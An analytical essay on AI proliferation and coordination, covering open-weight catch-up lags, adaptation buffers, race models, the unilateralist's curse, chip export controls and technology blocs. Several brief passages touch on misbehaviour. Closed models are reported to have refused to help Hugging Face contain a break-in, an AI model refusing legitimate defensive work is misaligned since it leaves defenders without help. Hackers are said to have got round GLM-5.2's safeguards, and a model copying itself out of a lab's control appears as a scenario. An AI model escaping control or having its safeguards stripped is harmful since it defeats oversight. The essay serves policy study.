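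Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a benchmark of developing attacks. Like Kimi K3's results, this suggests that the more dangerous skills take longer to spread.

A model can also become more capable after its release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to achieve this without changing the model, such as giving it more computing time for each answer or connecting it to other software. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Such methods cost far less than training a new model, and others can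 copy them freely once they are public. Defenders may therefore have less time than the lag on release day implies.

### Slow defences and adaptation buffers

Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could turn recent fixes into working attacks within hours. Of the eight it built against Windows, the slowest took 5.7 hours. Organisations install fixes much more slowly, because staff have to test each one to avoid crashes and often have to take systems offline.

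AI could also speed up defenders. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. But the slowest step would remain, because a hospital would still need to test its own fix before installing it on its patient monitors.

Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. They adapted to motor vehicles with driving licences, traffic laws and seat belts, which took decades to arrive. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives motor vehicles as an example, but warns that adapting to AI is harder because of how fast and how widely it is spreading.

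Toner accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready to prevent them. But since nobody can stop the spread for long, Toner wants governments and companies to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

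Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a broader case for this approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that restricting spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner suggests ways to use the time. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack, while companies build the latest models' abilities into defensive software. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases more closely and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this work does not involve AI.

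Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Early forecasts are especially important because the lag is so short. A browser maker can fix many flaws in the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber capabilities, but no country can re-equip its hospitals or develop a universal flu vaccine that quickly. That work has to start years before any lab trains the model.

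Toner does not promise that the strategy will succeed. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. The improvements that Goemans and colleagues describe could have that effect. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that societies could adapt to a loss of control over AI, because they have no experience of machines more capable than humans.

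Governments might also waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan want heavy investment in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, but they call the US government's record on it underwhelming. Resilience needs legislators, agencies and many local bodies to work together, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few companies by itself. Their account supports the premise that institutions adapt slowly, though they reject the restrictions that others base on it.

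Some governments already seem to doubt that they can restrict these capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI-accelerated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful offensive capabilities to benign users.

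### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely. They propose to manage the rivalry between great powers separately, through deterrence.

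Toner summarises their nonproliferation plan as three measures. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, developers would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks.

A serious argument for such a plan is that societies usually adapt by learning from failures, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had learned from it. If one successful attack would be catastrophic and the defence against it takes a decade to build, even a costly barrier that only partly works may be worth having.

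But the barrier would weaken every year. A government that tracks chips can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of them, but it cannot stop someone from running a finished model on eight. Securing one developer's weights achieves little once another publishes a comparable model, whose safeguards users can remove. The government would have to watch more and more people and machines to keep a fixed capability rare. Toner expects such a regime to be ineffective and to damage freedom.

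The two sides overlap. Toner is open to all three measures as part of a wider strategy and favours delaying the release of open equivalents. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, mean a delay of a year or two to give defenders time. The main disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is therefore about whether the restrictions should ever end. Even a delay of one or two years would be ambitious, because it is several times as long as most measured lags.

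### Misuse and carelessness

Although most people with access to a powerful model will do nothing terrible with it, a few exceptions are enough for the argument to hold. Suppose that each actor with a dangerous capability has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. With ten such actors, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 percent. With 1,000 actors, it is about 63 percent. The real risk would rise more slowly if defences improved as access spread or if later actors were less competent.

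Some people intend to misuse these models. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get round its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers. One of their questions is whether such conflicts will make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI advances. They divide the problem into three factors:

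expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that AI will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks, by helping more people plan them, and the share that succeed, by improving the plans. They are less sure about severity, because attackers still face physical obstacles. People in conflict zones also learn practical skills that open AI tools cannot teach, such as how to evade countermeasures. For example, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far, though, armed groups have learned human skills from one another, not AI expertise.

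These judgements are about the direction of each change, not its size. The paper also assumes that such groups will gain access to capable AI and does not forecast when. It gives reasons to expect misuse once capabilities have spread, but no independent evidence that they will spread soon.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. On average, those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks saw a 21 percent chance that these would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 12 percent chance with pragmatic precautions.

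These figures cover more than terrorism. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The category also includes weapons that powerful states develop for themselves, which would be dangerous even if AI never spread beyond those states. The figures are opinions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 27.5 percent.

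Leading AI developers can be careless too. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI caused the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by accident. Less experienced developers will probably make similar mistakes, so more developers would mean more accidents, though keeping AI in a few hands would not prevent them all.

### The case against restriction

Anyone who restricts access to AI gains power over those who want it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that enforced nonproliferation would need to restrict open-weight models, control online access to closed ones and decide which new models companies could release. It would need further powers as capabilities advanced. These restrictions would apply to people who had done nothing wrong, based on forecasts of harm.

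Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials said would help criminals hide. The government put export controls on the software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The parallel is imperfect because encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful for attack as for defense.

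Controls can also favor companies with good government relations. Lawfare warns that if officials license models by unclear standards, approval may depend at least as much on those relations as on safety.

The Delphi survey suggests that this objection should be taken seriously. The experts estimated an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI concentrating power and resources, compared with 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, the figures were 11 and 12 percent. The confidence intervals overlap too much to tell which danger is greater. The concentration category covers private companies as well as governments, but a policy that reduced misuse by concentrating control could replace one risk with another of about the same size.

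Restriction also takes tools away from defenders, such as the open model that Hugging Face used to contain a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Poorer countries have even more to lose. AISI notes that an organisation hosting an open-weight model privately sends no data to the provider. The open model is also often far cheaper. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If governments banned the open model, a small bank or health ministry that could not afford the closed one would have nothing comparable, while a well-funded criminal group might find another way to get the open model.

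Finally, restriction can hide flaws that more users would find. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download them, including attackers. But they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems they were testing. Models have flaws too, and some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

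This evidence has limits. A software maker that learns of a flaw can send a fix to every user, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or recall copies people have already downloaded. Defenders in the early internet era also took time to win. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. The Next Web quotes a critic of Delangue's argument who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

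The objections are much stronger against permanent control over who may use AI than against holding back one dangerous capability for a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

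### A thought experiment

Imagine a new model that is far better than any before it at finding serious flaws in software. Its developer could publish the weights for everyone on the same day, or give selected defenders access six months earlier. Consider how the choice would affect three organisations:

- A browser maker needs two months with the model to find and fix its worst flaws.
- A hospital needs 18 months, because it has to test and replace old equipment.
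- A ministry in a poor country also needs 18 months. It runs software that nobody else uses, and the developer leaves it off the list of defenders.

The table shows how many months each would remain vulnerable after attackers got the model. The middle column shows the case of a shorter head start of two weeks.

| Organisation | Everyone at once | Defenders two weeks earlier | Defenders six months earlier |
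|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hospital | 18 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Ministry not on the list | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Developers have already tried versions of this. Zhipu gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic set no such date, and require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cybersecurity work.

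The browser maker's result is realistic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Mozilla later used early access to Mythos Preview to look for more flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI covered one critical part of the browser much more thoroughly than older automated methods had.

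The hospital might be worse off than the table shows. Software makers would publish fixes during the six months, and attackers could use existing open models to turn some of those fixes into attacks. An organisation that updates slowly could therefore be in more danger during the head start, before the new model is public. The head start could also end early. If a rival published a comparable model after four months, the hospital would be vulnerable for 14 months instead of 12.

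The ministry benefits only if it is on the list. A longer list would protect more organisations but would also make a leak more likely. Whoever draws up the list decides which countries and companies get protection first, so even a temporary restriction concentrates some power.

If the model's new skill were instead designing dangerous viruses, a six-month delay would help very little, because vaccines and stockpiles take years. Defenders would also need the model less, since they can screen DNA orders and stockpile masks without it. A developer could reasonably publish the software model after six months and never publish the biological one. But falling training costs would probably let someone else build a comparable model within a few years, so work on the vaccines would have to start immediately.

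## What insufficient coordination means

Actors coordinate when they adjust their choices to one another's to reach a result that none of them can secure alone. Defenders can keep a head start only if rivals coordinate, because any one rival can end it by publishing a comparable model.

AI labs would have to agree on how thoroughly to test models, which weights to keep private and what to do in an emergency. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, mainly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have to withhold the same products from the same buyers, starting on the same date. The United States and China would have to agree on limits for the most dangerous systems and on how to check each other's compliance.

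Failures to do these things have different causes and need different remedies, though people often blame them all on "a lack of coordination". A lab may cut corners because it fears a rival, a developer may misjudge something harmful and release it, and a supplier may break ranks for profit.

### The race

Suppose two labs can each test their next model carefully or cut testing short to release it sooner. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with Lab A's first.

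| | Lab B tests carefully | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by cutting testing, whether Lab B tests carefully (4 instead of 3) or cuts testing too (2 instead of 1). Lab B faces the same choice, so both cut testing and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had if both had tested carefully. This is known as the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test carefully doesn't help unless someone can check and enforce it, because each lab gains by breaking it.

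A small change in the payoffs makes the problem much easier. If a lab that cuts testing while the other doesn't gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers stop trusting it, then each lab does best by testing carefully when the other does. Each lab now needs only to be confident that the other will test carefully.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, between 0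 and 1, is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

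*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
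| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams and with more enmity between them. However, more teams don't raise the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, though the risk is already low in that case. The race is also more dangerous when teams know their own capability than when they know no one's, because a team that knows it is weak has the most to gain from taking risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

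That last case is the closest to AI today, since public tests show roughly where each lab stands, except for models the labs hold back. It also suggests that rapid spread can do harm even without misuse, because a leader with followers close behind has less room to be cautious.

The model is mainly useful for showing which changes would help, such as joint projects, shared goals or fewer competitors. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes a race with one finish line and one winner, whereas real labs release one AI system after another and several stay in business. It also assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster.

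### Release by a single developer

A different problem arises when any one of several actors can do something that the rest cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of releasing something harmful, the probability that at least one does follows the same arithmetic as the risk of misuse:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of failing to hold back (*p*), the chance that at least one fails to (*P*) is 5 percent for one actor, about 23 percent for five and about 64 percent for twenty. Falling training costs increase the number of actors (*n*) that can reach a given level of capability, so this risk can grow even if no developer becomes less careful.

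Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone means well. Each actor estimates the value of an action to the world, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high when there are many actors. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to overpay.

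In one example, an action has a true value of −1, and the errors in actors' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. A historical case is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

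More trust between labs would slow a race, but it would not stop a developer that believes its release will do good. For that problem, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence before deciding, decide by majority vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If the true values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates, two actors should each act only on an estimate more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four only on one more than 1 standard deviation above zero. In 1974 American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

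AI developers would find a vote harder to arrange because they work under rival governments. If each developer follows its own country's laws, the same problem arises between countries, and the most permissive country decides. A rule that requires unanimous consent has the opposite fault, because any member can block a good decision, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

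The formula also assumes that actors judge independently. If twenty developers always reached the same verdict, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 5 percent, as with one developer. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 35 percent. But agreement helps only if the shared judgement is sound. If the developers' safety tests all miss the same danger, each developer is more likely to release something harmful, and a majority vote will not correct the error.

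*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have often done great good, and that societies already discourage dissent too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. The objection is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule. It has less force when applied to releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them afterward. The essay also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

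### The suppliers' problem

An export control fails if one supplier sells the buyer a good substitute. That supplier may be selling for the money, knowing exactly what the buyer will do with the product, rather than out of fear or by mistake.

Suppose a supplier values keeping a machine from a rival state at 100 and would earn 60 by selling it. Refusing achieves something only if every other supplier refuses too, so if *q* is the chance that they all do, the supplier should refuse only when

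*q* > profit from selling / value of denial

which here means above 60 percent. With one other supplier that is 90 percent reliable, refusing makes sense. With five others, each independently 90 percent reliable, *q* falls to 59 percent and the supplier sells. A control can therefore collapse because members doubt one another, even if all of them want it to work.

The longest test of such a control was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology, but the committee rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how its discipline weakened. Members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s these ran into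 the thousands each year. As the United States requested more, so did the others.

In the best-known breach, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, much as the calculation above would predict. One of France's excuses was that CoCom "did not work very well".

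ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* finds that this was the only evasion to bring a strong US response, although others had directly helped Soviet missile design. Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) recounts that US lawmakers called for a ban on imports from both companies, and that some wanted to act against the Japanese government as well.

Export controls may have slowed the Soviet Union even though some technology got through. In 1978 an official who had directed the Pentagon's controls estimated that they had contributed to a US lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both figures come from a department that wanted strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's own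 failure to absorb new technology held it back more than CoCom did.

Pressure on allies could also backfire. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European firms that were supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. It is not aimed at any particular country and lets each participant decide what to export. The United States has therefore bargained separately with the few countries that make what China needs. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the United States has to do this because the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan still control choke points in the supply chain.

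The main bargain concerns lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on chips. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, immersion DUV machines, can still help make fairly advanced chips. After the US controls of October 2022, the Netherlands reached a deal with Washington in January 2023 and made it public in March, according to The Verge. The Netherlands bars ASML from sending EUV machines to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion DUV models. Japan has restricted 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

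This brought the main suppliers much closer together, but they acted at different times and on different terms. Chinese firms used the months between the US announcement and the allied ones to stockpile DUV machines. Japan avoids naming China as the target. A former US official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress".

The rules also leave close substitutes on sale. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, US congressman John Moolenaar complains that ASML is using a loophole to ship one DUV model, the NXT:1965i. He asks for rules on it at least as strict as those on the more capable NXT:1980i.

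Some members of Congress now want to compel coordination instead of bargaining for it. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026), aims to hold ASML and Tokyo Electron to the tougher limits that their American competitors already face, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). Its sponsors later scaled it back but kept a ban or limit on immersion DUV sales to all of China, as Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports. Neither chamber had voted on the bill when TrendForce reviewed its progress.

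The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his government's concerns to Washington in June 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). According to a Dutch report in August, Washington was preparing to press for an almost complete ban on ASML's DUV sales and servicing in China (TrendForce, 2026, *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*). The Netherlands has meanwhile joined the US-led coalition Pax Silica, but it still has reservations about the bill (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*).

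Lind and Mastanduno expect this coalition to hold together less well than CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China's army also doesn't threaten Western Europe directly, as the Soviet army did. But so few countries make the most advanced machines that each can be fairly sure no outsider will replace it as a supplier.

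Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal new CoCom because it would force countries to choose sides openly, but their account of stockpiling shows a drawback of informal coordination. Suppliers could avoid much of this problem by agreeing privately on a common starting date for controls, without creating a new organisation.

### Whether AI is harder to coordinate than arms control

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI presents a harder coordination problem than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons did. The argument starts from five conditions that define a severe coordination failure in any field:

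- Several actors decide independently.
- Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
- Each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all held back.
- Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

Dasdan proves that, under these conditions, everyone presses ahead. The proof is sound but adds little to the prisoner's dilemma, because the third condition already contains the result. The argument depends on whether AI meets the conditions, and the third is the most doubtful. In the second version of the two labs' payoffs, a lab does better by being careful if its rival is careful. Dasdan argues that falling behind in AI could mean permanent defeat. That may be true of a single decisive breakthrough, but not of a market in which labs a few months behind survive.

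To compare fields, Dasdan rates each of the five conditions from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme), then multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change and the nuclear arms race each score 1,000. AI's score is about four times the others, not orders of magnitude higher as Dasdan says, and the difference depends entirely on ratings that Dasdan assigned. If the three conditions rated extreme for AI were rated high instead, AI would also score 1,000.

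The direct comparison with arms control uses eight other features, and AI ranks worst on all of them. Some of these judgements are convincing. AI has enormous commercial value, the same model can serve a company or an army, and leading in AI brings prestige, while having chemical weapons brings disgrace. But three of the eight features (strategic value, dual use and the overlap of economic and military motives) are largely the same fact counted three times. The table also lists biological weapons facilities as observable, although Dasdan later cites research that attributes the weakness of the biological weapons treaty to failed verification.

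The claims about verification and entry costs rest on a confusion between running a model and building a frontier one. Building one still takes a cluster of chips that inspectors can find and few developers can afford. Dasdan replies that better algorithms will let developers do the same work with less hardware. By Toner's distinction, this argument is strong for a fixed level of capability but weak for the frontier.

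As evidence, Dasdan points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years despite earlier international talks on governing weapons. This shows how fast an arms race can go between countries already at war, but it is little evidence about companies or states at peace. A more relevant example is the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Thousands of people signed it, but no pause followed. Dasdan says that evidence against the theory would include a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months that included the major developers.

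Dasdan makes a good case that an agreement to stop AI development would be harder to reach than most arms treaties were. The case is much weaker against narrower agreements, such as one on the largest training runs or one on what to do after an accident.

### Plans for when prevention fails

Frontier safety policies are documents in which labs say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave out how labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Each policy has its own internal triggers, and nobody outside the lab knows how it would act once a trigger was met.

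Mengesha's explanation is that preparedness is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, while the lab that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost. Labs also prefer vague plans, because a precise commitment limits how they can respond to a competitor.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a lab's control, and each organisation would file a plan saying what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the organisations would rehearse together. Organisations with good plans could gain access to public computing resources or government contracts. An organisation that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond.

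The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this diagnosis, because an agreed emergency procedure might have given the company access to the closed models that refused to help it. Still, one incident cannot show how common such failures are. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, so the case for it rests on comparisons with nuclear safety and public health. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that companies might influence the choice of scenarios.

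Armstrong and colleagues' result on information also suggests that a registry could intensify a race if it revealed how far ahead each lab was, though emergency plans need not reveal that. Some plans could themselves weaken safety. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. If several labs filed that plan, one careless lab could release all the others from their commitments.

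Most labs would lose little by joining the registry, which gives it a large advantage over a pause. It could also start in one country or among a few companies, and expand if it worked.

### Whether competition can produce safety by itself

Perhaps labs do not need to coordinate on safety, because unsafe products lose customers, damage reputations and lead to lawsuits. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the racing model, similarly suggests that teams may have to make their systems safe to make them useful. For example, companies will not pay for an AI agent that deletes their files.

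The model partly supports this. When teams don't know how they rank, they choose full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. This condition is easier to meet when skill matters more, there are fewer teams and each team minds a rival's success less. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 need a *µ* of 1, while five such teams need a *µ* of 2.5. But fear of disaster alone does not end the race. Every team in the model already treats a disaster as a total loss, and most of the combinations in the table still end in a high risk of one.

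Liability has a limit too, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance or rules that apply before release could narrow the gap, but governments would have to impose them, preferably in more than one country.

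Customers are good at punishing developers when a model's faults hurt the customers themselves, but they have much less reason to do so when the model helps someone else attack a hospital. The attacker may choose a model because its safeguards are easy to remove. If the model's weights are open, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used, in which case the developer faces neither a lawsuit nor damage to its reputation.

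Competition among suppliers of restricted technology works against safety. The customer is the country the controls are meant to stop, and if one firm refuses its order, another may fill it, as Toshiba feared the French would.

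## What a technology bloc is, tested on Pax Silica and WAICO

Suppliers can keep a restriction in place more easily if they belong to a lasting group. The United States is building one for AI through Pax Silica. China has founded a different kind of body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and news reports now describe two rival camps. Pax Silica's members control most of the inputs a bloc would need but have promised each other very little. WAICO's members have signed a treaty, but it gives them no joint control over chips or minerals and is open to every state.

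### Fragmentation, balkanisation, decoupling and blocs

Fragmentation, the broadest of these terms, means that countries stop sharing the same rules, institutions or suppliers, whether or not anyone intended it. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, gives the example of taxes on digital companies. When talks on reforming the international tax system stalled, governments brought in their own, and companies now face different rules in different countries.

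Balkanisation is the division of a shared technology into separate, poorly compatible systems. "Vulcanisation", strictly a way of hardening rubber, is sometimes used to mean the same thing. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface, which Weymouth describes as the industry's de facto standard. It would be balkanisation if many Chinese developers followed DeepSeek in adapting their software to Huawei's chips and stopped supporting Nvidia's.

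Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of trade and technical ties between two economies. One example is China's campaign, informally known as "Delete America", to depend less on US technology companies. Decoupling does not necessarily make technology incompatible. For example, a Chinese ministry that replaces an American database with a Chinese one can keep using the same file formats.

A technology bloc is a group of states and firms that coordinate control over key technology inputs and exclude outsiders. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan acted much like one when they restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. A bloc can form without balkanisation. China's chip factories, for example, still use older Dutch machines of the same design as those in other countries.

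### Two explanations of why blocs form

Weymouth, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, starts from the power of companies. Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC does 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking. OpenAI decides who may use its most advanced models and on what terms. Weymouth calls such companies "digital warlords" because governments need the technology these companies control but cannot fully control the companies. Trade rules do little to help, since governments designed them to restrain other governments.

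A government can respond alone, for example by banning an app or restricting exports. But no country has all the chips, engineers, energy and capital that AI requires, so governments ally with the states and companies that have what they lack. The companies gain markets, resources and more predictable regulation.

If Weymouth is right, blocs should include companies as partners, and states should join them even when no rival has threatened them. A state should also be able to belong to several blocs, perhaps one for compute and another for energy.

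In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to spy on others or cut them off. In 2012, for example, the payment-messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of Western sanctions. States that have been spied on or cut off, or expect to be, have a reason to look for ways to leave the network.

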